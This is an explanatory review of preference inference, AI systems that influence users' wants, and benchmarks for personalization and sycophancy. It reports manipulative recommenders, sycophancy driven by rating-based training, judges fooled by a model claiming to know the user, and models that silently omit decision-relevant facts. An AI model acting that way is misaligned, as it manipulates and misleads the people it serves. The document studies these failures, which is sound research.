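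Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann show why this doesn't help here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write out the explanation. Running the planner on the reward function in any pair that fits reproduces Ruth's behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a programmer who has the behaviour needs only a line or two more to write "she wants whatever she does" or "she wants nothing and does this anyway", so these absurd pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the signs adds only a few characters, so the correct explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

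A sensible explanation has to include more, because it must specify where Ruth goes wrong and by how much, and human errors are detailed. In experiments on anchoring, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that the explanations people would accept are more complex than the absurd ones. They argue for this part as a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation. The results about simplicity also depend on using a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language that gives the right answer a very short name.

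*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, calls such rival sets of preferences "prediction-identical". If two explanations predict the same actions, no observation can change their relative likelihood. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict what Ruth will ask for next. But an assistant that tries to help her has to act on one explanation, and the best action depends on which explanation is correct. Without further assumptions, whatever the assistant does, its shortfall under some reward function will be at least half the largest possible shortfall.

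The obvious objection is that people work out what their friends want every day, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable want and what counts as a mistake. The result therefore rules out inferring wants without assumptions, but still allows many inferences that use them. Nobody building an assistant will seriously consider that Ruth wants the opposite of everything she asks for. The realistic disagreement is over whether she wants drafts or wants to learn but is tired, since both explanations fit all fifty evenings.

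The most common remedy is to assume a planner. If we assume that people are rational apart from random slips, we can infer a good deal about their values from their choices, though repeated mistakes will still mislead us. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how much ambiguity remains under each of the standard assumptions about behaviour, and exactly how far a person can depart from an assumption before it leads to false conclusions about what they want. Other researchers assume a specific bias, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimate its strength along with the preferences.

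Varying the options a person is offered helps identify what they want once the planner is fixed. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) assumes that two systems share a person's decisions in a particular way, and shows that choices from menus of two and three options then identify the preference uniquely. The method compares the odds of picking one option over another with and without a third option on the menu. For Ruth, that could mean offering a draft or comments on some evenings, and a draft, comments or a lesson on others. Researchers can test the model by using the estimates to predict what she would choose from longer menus. A failed prediction would count against the model, but a successful one would not rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's rival explanations, because they can match any behaviour.

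Another remedy is to look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand that loses only to one unlikely pair of cards. Bob bets confidently, and Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his manner, that he has the winning cards. These opposite motives lead to the same move. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it bets when those chances are high or low. Even this relies on the labels in the code meaning what they appear to mean, and people have no such labels.

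The remaining remedy is to ask Ruth what she wants. Her remark that she wants to learn is also behaviour, so strictly speaking, the same theorem applies to it. The remark becomes evidence about what she wants once researchers assume that, in the right conditions, people usually mean what they say. This is a fairly modest normative assumption. It can be wrong for Ruth on a given day, which is a good reason to ask her more than once and in different ways.

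### When the assistant changes what the user wants

So far Ruth's wants have stayed fixed while the observer tried to discover them, but an assistant she uses every day may change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this by letting the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, $\theta$, which the AI's actions can alter. The same person can then score the same action differently at different times.

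In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which keeps him in his natural state or returns him to it. In his natural state, Bob gives doing nothing 10 points and being shown conspiracy theories −100. As a believer, he gives doing nothing −100 and being shown conspiracy theories 100. Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the AI takes the same action three times in a row.

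| Whose judgement counts | Conspiracies three times | Nothing three times |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |

Leaving Bob alone is the best choice only by the preferences he had at the start. If Bob judges at the end, the AI does best by changing him, even if it acts only once. The change makes him approve of what the AI did, so he gives that single action 100 points, whereas an unconverted Bob gives inaction 10.

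Carroll and colleagues argue that current training methods resemble these ways of scoring. A recommender that maximizes clicks over time uses the person's judgement at each moment. Training a chatbot on ratings is similar to judging at the end, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. This is one explanation of sycophancy, since flattery can make the rater favour an answer.

Judging everything by the user's initial preferences causes other problems. If Bob was already a believer when the company recorded his preferences, the best policy by this standard is to keep him one, and to convert him back if he has doubts. This standard can even favour changing someone into a person who hates the result. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An AI that scores well by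 his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. A personal assistant that relied for years on a profile from Ruth's first week could make either mistake.

The problem is harder to notice when it develops gradually. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) represents tastes and items as directions in space, and a person's liking for an item depends on how closely the two directions line up, from −1 to 1. Each time a person sees something they like, their taste turns slightly towards it. A recommender can then get almost perfect ratings by choosing any item the person likes even a little and showing it repeatedly. By the paper's formula, if liking starts at 0.1 and the step size is 0.1, liking reaches about 0.74 after 25 showings and 0.996 after 50. To the company, the recommender would seem to have learned the user's taste very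 well, when it had learned almost nothing about that taste and had changed it instead.

The model leaves out boredom, which would stop many people well before the fiftieth showing. The paper proposes rewarding the recommender for keeping people's preferences close to where they began, and shows that a suitable mixture of items can nearly achieve this if the collection is varied enough. This reward would protect someone from drifting into a taste they never chose, but it would also penalize an assistant that helped Ruth enjoy writing.

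Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that AI systems will inevitably change what people want, and that designers should place limits on how. One of these limits is a formal measure of reflective endorsement:

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T)$$

Here $\tau$ is the whole course of events, including what the AI did and how the person's beliefs and preferences developed. $\theta_T$ is the person's preference state at the end, and $D_{\text{refl}}$ is how dissatisfied they are when they look back from there. $D_{\text{refl}}$ is high if they think some readily available change to what happened would have been better. A system is acceptable by this measure if $J_{\text{refl}}$ stays within a set tolerance.

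This measure catches many problems that a thumbs-up would miss. If Ruth likes every draft at the time but regrets the whole year in December, the system fails. But because the measure uses her final preferences, it can miss a change in the preferences themselves. If a year of finished drafts has removed her wish to write, she looks back without regret and the system passes. In Bob's case, suppose that dissatisfaction is how many points higher the other course of action would have scored. Bob has no regrets whether or not he is converted, so both courses get a perfect score of zero. Judging by his final score rewards the AI for converting him. This measure doesn't, but it doesn't discourage it either.

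Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring an AI when preferences can change, and find faults in all of them. Making the system shortsighted removes some incentives to influence people but leaves others, such as the incentive to use clickbait. Using the preferences people would have had without the AI rules out the AI helping anyone improve those preferences. Their most cautious proposal, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind they could reach. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be made better for one state of mind without becoming worse for another. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Kanwal and Tran object that the standard would probably often lead to inaction in real cases, and that designers also need some way to judge which changes in preference are acceptable.

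Carroll and colleagues give a second example, in which doing nothing is harder to defend. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once she has exercised, she rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100. Bob's numbers are the same, yet many people who want the AI to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana. Any rule based only on the numbers has to treat the two cases alike.

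Some of Kanwal and Tran's other limits use information that isn't in the numbers. Epistemic integrity forbids the system from increasing the factual errors behind people's preferences. This rules out showing Bob conspiracy theories but not giving Diana an honest nudge. Bounded influence compares how a person's preferences develop under the AI with how they would have developed under some baseline, and caps both the total difference and the speed of change. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline or the details of how to measure dissatisfaction.

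The baseline matters a great deal for Ruth because nobody has told her anything false. If the baseline is having no assistant, and she would have kept wanting to write, then losing that wish counts as influence. If the baseline is a human colleague who would have written every appeal for her, she might have lost the wish anyway, and the assistant would stay within the limit.

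## What automated benchmarks of personalization measure

Testing whether an assistant has changed what Ruth wants would take a comparison group and a lot of time. Most researchers who compare personalized models instead use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that a program can score without further input from the user. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026), for example, evaluates 54 models on data from only 42 people.

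Some automated benchmarks compare the model's text with text that the user wrote, and others check whether the model remembers a stated preference and acts on it. When researchers have neither the user's writing nor a stated preference to check against, they often use another language model, called an LLM judge, to score how well an answer suits the user.

### Resemblance to the user's own writing

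LongLaMP, a benchmark of long-form writing, gives a model some of a person's earlier texts, such as product reviews, and has it write the next one. A metric then compares the result with what the person actually wrote. Older metrics count shared words and phrases, so they penalize a text that makes the same points in different words. *ExPerT* (Salemi, Killingback and Zamani, 2025) compares the points instead.

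Their method uses a language model to break both texts into "aspects", each with the sentences that support it. The language model pairs each aspect with the closest one in the other text, or with none. It then decides whether the two agree in content and whether they agree in style. A pair scores 1 if both agree, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Precision $P$ is the total score divided by the number of aspects in the model's text. Recall $R$ is the total divided by the number in the user's text. The final score combines them:

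$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose Ruth's appeal makes four points and the model's version makes five. Two points match in both content and style, and a third matches in content only, for a total of 2.5. Then $P = 0.5$, $R = 0.625$ and $F$ is about 0.56. The model loses marks for leaving out a point Ruth made and for adding points she didn't, even if the additions would have raised more money.

To check ExPerT, Salemi and colleagues had annotators look at 100 pairs of generated texts and pick the one closer to what the user had written. ExPerT agreed with the majority of annotators 74% of the time. ROUGE-L, a common measure of shared word sequences, agreed 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. These were hard cases, because the researchers kept only pairs on which the metrics disagreed. Salemi and colleagues think that only the person who wrote the prompt can reliably judge the output,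 but that bringing the same people back for every study is impractical. They instead used other people and told them to judge similarity. The result therefore shows that ExPerT measures similarity fairly well, but not whether the users would have wanted the texts it
 favors.

A score of 0.56 is also hard to interpret without knowing what a real person's text would score. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (Sawant, 2026) provides that comparison for style. Its main metric is LUAR, a model trained on millions of Reddit posts to recognize when two texts have the same author. Sawant had a language model, Qwen 3 32B, write posts in the styles of 50 bloggers from neutral summaries of their real posts' content.

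| Compared with a blogger's real posts | LUAR similarity |
|---|---|
| Other real posts by the same blogger (the human ceiling) | 0.756 |
| Real posts by a different blogger (the cross-author floor) | 0.626 |
| Generated posts, three personalized methods | 0.494 to 0.508 |
| Generated posts, no personalization | 0.484 |

By this measure, a stranger's post resembled the blogger's writing more than the model's imitation did. Sawant also compared the imitations with each other. Two imitations of the same blogger scored as more alike than two imitations of different bloggers about 92% of the time, but matching imitations to the real bloggers worked only 63% of the time, where 50% is chance.

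Much of the gap between 0.5 and 0.626 could arise because LUAR detects that a machine wrote the text. LUAR must detect more than that, because, as Sawant argues, it could not otherwise tell the imitations apart so well. The result covers only English blog posts, two fairly small models and methods that work through the prompt. Training a model on one person's writing might work better.

In Sawant's study, an LLM judge listed five style traits for each blogger and counted how many appeared in each text. The clear winner was a method that had a language model write a profile of the blogger's style and then generated a post from that profile. Its posts showed 54% of the traits, while the bloggers' own posts showed only 43%. A method can't be more faithful to a person's style than the person is, so the count was measuring something else. The trait list and the profile both came from asking a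 language model for the blogger's noticeable habits, so the method's posts were built around the kind of habits the judge counted. Repeating the trait extraction for the same blogger also gave largely different traits.

The correlation between the judge's scores and LUAR's was 0.013, so which method won would have depended on the researcher's choice of metric. *PersonalBench* (2026), a later version of the study, reports correlations of at most 0.17 even after adding ROUGE-L. Small choices in the set-up also matter. The judge attributed 22% of the unpersonalized texts to the right blogger when the prompt contained a neutral summary, and 50% when it contained the first sentence of the real post instead.

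Measuring how closely a model's draft matches Ruth's own writing is reasonable for her condolence letter. For the funding appeal, though, this measure rewards the model for asking for money too late, as she does.

### Recall of stated preferences

Zhao, Hong and colleagues introduced the PrefEval benchmark in *Evaluating Personalized Preference Following in LLMs*. It has 3,000 pairs of a preference and a later request, spread over 20 everyday topics. For example, a user might mention that she never flies and, after many conversations about other things, ask how to get to a conference in Lisbon. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) describes the multiple-choice version, in which the model chooses among four answers and only one fits the preference. The score is the share of questions it gets right, and guessing would give 25%. In the other version, the model writes its own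 answer.

Open-ended answers need a judge, but the judge's task is narrow. *Memory Tax* (2026) reprints the judge's instructions for the preference questions in LongMemEval, a memory benchmark. Under these instructions, a response is correct "as long as it recalls and utilizes user's personal information correctly". If a user prefers trains, for example, a train itinerary to Lisbon would pass even if it were a poor one.

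This kind of test has a clear answer key, and a model that fails it can't serve anyone for long. But it requires the user to have stated the preference. PrefEval includes preferences it calls implicit, but in one form, the user picks one of four options the assistant offers and says why. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) considers this essentially a direct statement. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) uses hidden facts that take at least one step of reasoning to find. For example, a user might ask for snack ideas and mention that her mother has been nagging her about sugar since starting metformin. The model has to infer that diabetes runs in the family.

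Good recall doesn't guarantee that a model will act well on what it recalls. Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AlpsBench*, found that adding an explicit memory improved recall but did not by itself make answers fit people's preferences better. In *FinPerMA* (2026), a benchmark of financial advice, a model using one memory system scored about the same on factual recall as a model that had the whole history in its prompt, 27.7 against 27.1. On tracking preferences it scored only 31.9 against 52.9, so the memory system had lost much of what the facts implied about the person.

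A model can also remember a preference but attach it to the wrong person. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), models inferred users' own preferences correctly 42.1% of the time, but only 17.5% of the time when they had to tell someone else's preference from the user's. If Ruth once asked for a vegan menu for her sister, the model may later suggest vegan recipes for Ruth herself.

### A judge's view of fit

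People never state most of what they like about an answer. A user may prefer blunt replies without ever having said so or written anything that shows what a good reply would look like. LLM judges can score such answers cheaply, but irrelevant details easily sway their scores. Salemi and colleagues found that swapping the order of two texts changed one judge's verdict in 88% of cases, and that adding a sentence claiming the text was entirely right raised the judge's average score by 12.9%.

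In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) fooled a judge more directly by telling a model to act as if it knew the user well, while giving it no information about the user. The judge rated the model's personalization at 1.78, against 0.81 for a generic baseline.

Their benchmark, Arbitrary Preference Mapping, gets round the problem by making the users' preferences random. Each simulated user, a language model told to play a particular person, has a vector of traits $a_u$. A trait such as enthusiasm is +1 if the user's messages show it, −1 if they show the opposite, and 0 if it plays no part. A hidden table $C$ converts these traits into preferences about answers:

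$$p_u = C\,a_u$$

A positive entry in $p_u$ means that the user likes answers with a certain quality, such as persuasiveness, and a negative entry means that the user dislikes them. The judge never has to say whether an answer suits the user. It only scores how strongly answer $y$ shows each quality $j$, written $J_j(y)$, and the benchmark works out the reward:

$$r = \sum_j p_{u,j}\,J_j(y)$$

Suppose an enthusiastic user gets an answer that the judge scores 7 for persuasiveness. If this run's table lists enthusiastic people as liking persuasion, the reward is +7. In a run with the opposite sign, the same answer gets −7. The signs are random and average zero, so a model that ignores the user gets an average reward of zero, even if the judge scores its answers highly.

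Spohn and colleagues prove this for models that don't use the user's history, but the same algebra applies to a model that uses the history only to copy the user's style. Its answers depend on the user's traits and not on the hidden table, so its gains and losses also cancel. Assuming that enthusiastic people want enthusiastic answers does no better. To score consistently above zero, a model must learn from feedback what users with a given trait have liked, and then recognize that trait in a new user. APM is one of the few automated tests that a model can't pass just by copying style.

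Models take the shortcut that APM blocks. Every model tested in *FinPerMA* scored 4.5 to 11.2 points lower on people who departed from their type than on people who fit it.

In APM's main experiment, personalization methods used ratings from 4,000 simulated users to tailor answers to 1,000 new ones, given two earlier messages from each. One group of methods retrieved the three most similar training users and showed the model what those users had liked. Another, called routing, applied a small classifier to the new user's messages to choose one style instruction, such as "be persuasive" or "avoid being persuasive". The results for Qwen-3.5-27B compare each method with an unpersonalized answer.

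| Method | Users better off for each user worse off |
|---|---|
| No personalization | 1.04 |
| Retrieval, with examples of liked and disliked answers | 1.17 |
| Retrieval, with summaries of what users liked | 1.16 |
| Routing | 1.79 |
| Routing, told the user's strongest preference | 2.88 |

Excluding ties, routing gave a better answer to about 64% of users. The ratio of wins to losses rose from 1.79 to 2.21 with four earlier messages instead of two, so the main difficulty was working out who the user was. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, neither retrieval nor a learned soft prompt (similar to the soft tokens in PRISM-X) made a difference.

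Personalizing Qwen through routing also lowered its accuracy by 10.5 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and by 4.5 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Spohn and colleagues call the side effects generally small, but a ten-point loss on TruthfulQA seems a lot to give up for a preferred tone.

The randomness that makes APM fair also makes its simulated users unrealistic. Real people's traits predict their preferences to some extent, but a method that uses this knowledge sensibly gets no credit in APM. The simulated users also have no views about their own preferences, so APM can't represent someone who enjoys flattery and later regrets it.

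### The judges compared with people

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested how well results from invented users and LLM judges hold up against human data. The study used 550 real conversations from 50 users and divided personalization into three stages: working out facts about the user, choosing which facts matter for a new request, and writing an answer that uses them.

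The extraction stage used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, grouped by hashed IP address. Llama-3.3-70B inferred lasting attributes of each user, and human annotators checked them against the conversations. They judged a further 22% of the attributes problematic when the conversations were real rather than synthetic. GPT-5.4 then classified the 1,225 attributes that annotators had marked as uncertain or wrong. It attributed 53.9% to overgeneralization, such as inferring that someone "is learning French" from one translation request, and 16.1% to confusing the task with the person, such as inferring five years of marketing experience from a made-up cover letter.

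Many of these errors were easy to fix. A small classifier trained on the annotators' decisions flagged doubtful attributes and sent them back to the model for revision. In a trial on 250 attributes, this raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

For the selection stage, annotators and five language models judged whether a user attribute should affect the answer to a request, across 3,969 pairings of attribute and request. People said yes about 20% of the time and the models 40 to 60% of the time. One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory. Average agreement was 0.597 among the models, 0.426 among the people, and only 0.300 between models and people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A researcher who checked one LLM judge against another would therefore have been falsely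 reassured.

For the writing stage, each model received only the attributes that most annotators had considered relevant. Annotators saw a personalized and a generic answer in random order and rated their preference from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. They rated 54.6% of the personalized answers equal to or worse than the generic ones, though the average rating was 3.18, so personalization helped slightly overall. This is a weak result for models that had been told which facts mattered. In a separate benchmark of 21 models, *PrefDisco* (Li et al., 2026) found that 29.0% of simple attempts to personalize fitted the user's preferences worse than a generic answer.

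All five LLM judges were more generous than the people.

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

Some model judges scored answers higher for announcing the personalization with openings like "Given your interest in machine learning", whether or not the rest of the answer had changed. People were almost indifferent to these openings. Models that used them more in their own answers also tended to reward them more as judges (a correlation of 0.90, but across only five models). Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used them and penalized them more than people did.

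The human judges were three annotators recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They read other people's conversations, and the new requests came from a separate dataset, not from those users. The annotators were therefore judging which answer a stranger with a certain attribute ought to prefer. Their ratings correlated with each other at only 0.325. The ratings of a fourth annotator who agreed with the others to the same degree would correlate with the average at roughly 0.44, not much higher than the figure for the best LLM judges. The inflated scores are therefore a clearer fault in the LLM judges than the low correlations.

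Zhang and colleagues say that ideally the user a response is personalized for would judge it. Until that happens, we know from the 54.6% only that the personal touches did not impress onlookers. Some users might have liked them, and others might have found more to dislike, since only the users would know which attributes were false. Simulated users are not an adequate substitute, because they differ from real ones in ways that affect the results.

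### Revising a preference that nobody has withdrawn

A model that only repeats what a user said gives the same answers as one that understands the user, as long as the user's preferences don't change. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) followed 1,554 sustained interests in records of real online activity and found that people kept returning to 77% of them, so a model that always repeated the old preference would appear to understand the user most of the time.

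To separate the two, a test needs a preference that has changed without the user saying so. Suppose Ruth mentions that she has enrolled in a fundraising course with a written exam, but says nothing about drafts or comments. An assistant that repeats her past preferences would send another finished draft, while one that understands her would at least suspect that she now wants practice.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) has 4,245 questions about users' preferences, some of which had changed and some of which hadn't. The researchers invented 360 users, decided in advance how each one's preferences would develop, and had language models write six months of conversations to match. In their leading example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but doesn't state her new preference, though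 in many of the histories later conversations reflect the change. The model reads the history and picks the best of five replies to a new message. When a preference has changed and the user had expressed the old one, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference exactly. A model that chooses it has probably retained the old preference correctly but failed to update it.

Li and colleagues also studied how often real preferences change this way by asking 160 people to rate their preferences before and after planned events in their lives. About 17.5% of events shifted several related preferences by three points or more on a seven-point scale. A model that assumed a new personality after every life event would therefore usually be wrong.

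Of the 25 models in the main test, the best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right. Ten did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. This is possible because Li and colleagues had filtered the questions with five models, some of them also among the 25, and removed any question that one of the five answered correctly without the full history. When models were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. Accuracy was 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both effects appeared in all 25 models, but they are small. Most of the errors came from something other than relying on outdated preferences, and the models did badly even on preferences that had not changed.

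A follow-up on 200 questions isolates the problem better. Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations, so the models did not have to search for them. The researchers then added one sentence in which the user stated the change.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full six-month history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
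| Relevant conversations and a stated change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, but stating the change in preference did. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked nearly as well, so the models weren't just matching words. They could use the information when they didn't have to infer it themselves. Even then, GPT-6 Astra missed half the questions, which suggests that applying a known preference was also difficult.

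A model can also fail in a simpler way, by relying on a preference after the user has said it changed. In *When Context Changes* (2026), a user switches from visual learning to reading and later mentions the visual preference as a past one. Moving that mention closer to the question raised the share of outdated answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either position. *STALE* (2026) also covers memories that later events imply are no longer true.

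Large consumer assistants use retrieval to search old chats. HorizonBench tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.5 the ten passages that best matched the question's keywords instead of the full history. The model's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search found the conversation about the life event less often than a random draw would have. Such a conversation may share few words with the question, as with Ruth's remark about an exam and a request for a funding appeal.

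The answer key is open to some doubt because a life event doesn't determine what a person will want. Some new chief executives, for example, want Socratic discussion more than they did before. Li and colleagues gave three annotators the old preference and the user's remarks about the event, and the majority picked the intended new preference on 86.7% of 60 questions, so people would guess most of the changes. But guessing them requires an idea of what chief executives or exam candidates usually want, which is close to the stereotyping that APM was designed to exclude. The five-reply format also leaves out asking the user, which may be the best response to an implied change.

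### What a high score establishes

| What the benchmark scores | What a high score establishes | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to the user's text | The model can make the user's points or write in their style. | It copies habits that harm the user. |
| Recall of stated preferences | It keeps what the user said and applies it to a relevant request. | The user has outgrown the preference or never meant it. |
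| An LLM judge's view of overall fit | The answer looks personal to another model. | The model knew nothing about the user. |
| Reward under APM's hidden mapping | The method learned what certain users like from their ratings, without copying or stereotypes. | Real users would withdraw their approval after some thought. |
| Revision after a life event | The model can recognize when an old statement has probably expired. | It guessed what most people would want, and this user is different. |

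None of these scores depends on a divergence case, a request on which a user's habits and their reflective preferences call for different answers.

A few recent benchmarks come closer to testing whether a model serves its user. *PairPref* (2026) keeps a preference and a request fixed and changes only the situation, so that the preference should guide the answer in one version but not the other. It also distinguishes between open and unstated departures from the preference. That matters to Ruth, who can object to a departure only if she notices it.

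*Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests how a stored preference for short answers affects models' responses in 100 scenarios where the user has a decision to make. Luna and Haiku hardly changed their answers, but some other models shortened theirs by leaving out information that the decision depended on. In most of those cases, the answer gave no sign that anything was missing. A recall benchmark would have marked the short answers correct. People who say they like brevity presumably still want to hear a fact that would change their mind, though the benchmark's designers assumed this on the users' behalf.

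## Tests for whether a model mirrors its user

Suppose Ruth asks her assistant whether she can leave the request for money in the last paragraph of her funding appeal, and the answer is yes. The assistant may have assessed the appeal or copied her taste. To find out which, researchers ask the same question with different information about the user and check whether the verdict changes or only the manner of the answer.

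### The same question with different users

In the basic design, the model gets the same question under three conditions, with no information about the user, with the user's own profile, and with someone else's profile. Some researchers add a condition with a long, unrelated text, because prompt length can itself affect the answer. A model's answers also vary between runs, so each condition needs several runs.

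Suppose that without any information about Ruth, the model advises her to move the request up.

| When the verdict becomes "it's fine where it is" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Never, though the wording changes | The model adapts only its manner. |
| Only with Ruth's own profile | Something in her profile changed the verdict. |
| With Ruth's profile and with a stranger's | Any profile makes the model more lenient. |
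| After a long, unrelated text as well | A longer prompt makes the model more lenient. |

Even if the model's verdict changes only when Ruth's profile changes, the model may not be mirroring her, because the profile could contain a good reason for the new verdict. Researchers therefore need an independent standard for when the model should agree with her.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues ran a thorough version of this test at Meta. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented person. They labelled the claim in each message in advance, for example as false or as disputed among experts. An LLM judge then counted agreement as inappropriate only if the claim called for correction or qualification. The judge matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

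| What the model received before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The person's own profile | +6.97 |
| Someone else's profile | Little change |
| A long conversation about science, maths and coding | −1.45 |
| A long conversation revealing a person's life and views, with no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| The person's own profile, then the long science conversation | +2.42 |

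The person's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A stranger's profile had little effect, so neither a longer prompt nor the mere presence of a profile explains the increase. But each message was written to suit one person, so the stranger's profile may have had little effect because it was irrelevant to the message. A stricter control would keep the person's own profile and reverse only the opinion that bears on the question.

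### Agreement and perspective

A model can mirror a user without telling them they are right. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) separates two forms of sycophancy. In agreement sycophancy, the model protects the user's good opinion of themselves by agreeing too much or flattering them. In perspective sycophancy, the model presents a subject too much from the user's point of view, as when it explains tax policy to a conservative in conservative terms.

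The researchers studied both with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 US students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an AI, averaging 90 queries each. To test agreement, the researchers took ten posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. They chose posts where readers had blamed the poster and rewrote them so that any student might have sent them. They counted an answer as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

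| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's conversations (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

The memory profile summarized the same conversations, so it contained no new information about the student. But it came with an instruction to personalize, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the user's context. Two other facts fit this explanation. Models that understood a student's personality better were not significantly more agreeable, and the conflicts came from Reddit users, so none of the profiles described the person whose conflict it was.

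Conversations containing nothing about the student also raised agreement, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Without that control, all of Gemini's 12-point rise would have looked like a response to the user. The Llama figures are less reliable because the model produced gibberish with many of the long contexts, and the researchers excluded those cases.

To test whether models mirror a user's political perspective, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or inflation. The models answered with and without access to students' conversations. The students then rated how closely the answers reflected their own political views on a four-point scale, without knowing which answers had drawn on their conversations. On average, access to the conversations made no significant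 difference to the ratings.

The models' answers were closer to students' views when the model had inferred those views accurately. Each model wrote a guess at the student's politics, and the student rated its accuracy. GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students and Claude's for 45%. Students whose views the model described very accurately rated its policy answers closer to their own views than students whose views it declined to guess, by about 0.24 points for GPT and 0.4 points for Claude.

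A null result on perspective mirroring may therefore mean only that the model hadn't worked out the user's views. The same model might mirror them after a year of conversations. It is also hard to say when this kind of mirroring is excessive, because many policies could answer the question and the model can choose one the student likes without saying anything false.

### Three side effects of a profile

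In August 2026, Wang, Wu and colleagues published a broader test called PRISK in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They asked 13 models the same questions with no user information, with a profile, with retrieved memories, and with both, and looked for three side effects.

Irrelevant personalization means bringing in facts about the user that have nothing to do with the question. When a retired police officer asked how GDP differs from GNP, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a correct definition, then added that GDP measures an economy much as crime statistics measure a city's safety. When a user asked what liquidity means, Gemini 2.5 Pro began with condolences for the user's grandparent.

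Preference narrowing means leaving out options that would have helped the user. The researchers combined 100 requests for advice with 50 invented people, collected all the options models suggested, and marked which ones would be useful to each person. They then measured the share of useful options each answer included.

An LLM judge measured sycophantic bias by scoring how far an answer had moved from a neutral one towards the user's preferences. The best score on all three measures is 100. These are some of the results without and with a profile.

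| Model | Avoids irrelevant facts | Includes useful options | Resists sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100 → 97.3 | 86.5 → 46.9 | 99.5 → 64.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 → 86.3 | 87.4 → 34.2 | 76.2 → 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 → 26.5 | 86.2 → 40.1 | 49.0 → 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4 → 10.7 | 71.3 → 37.0 | 55.1 → 0.9 |
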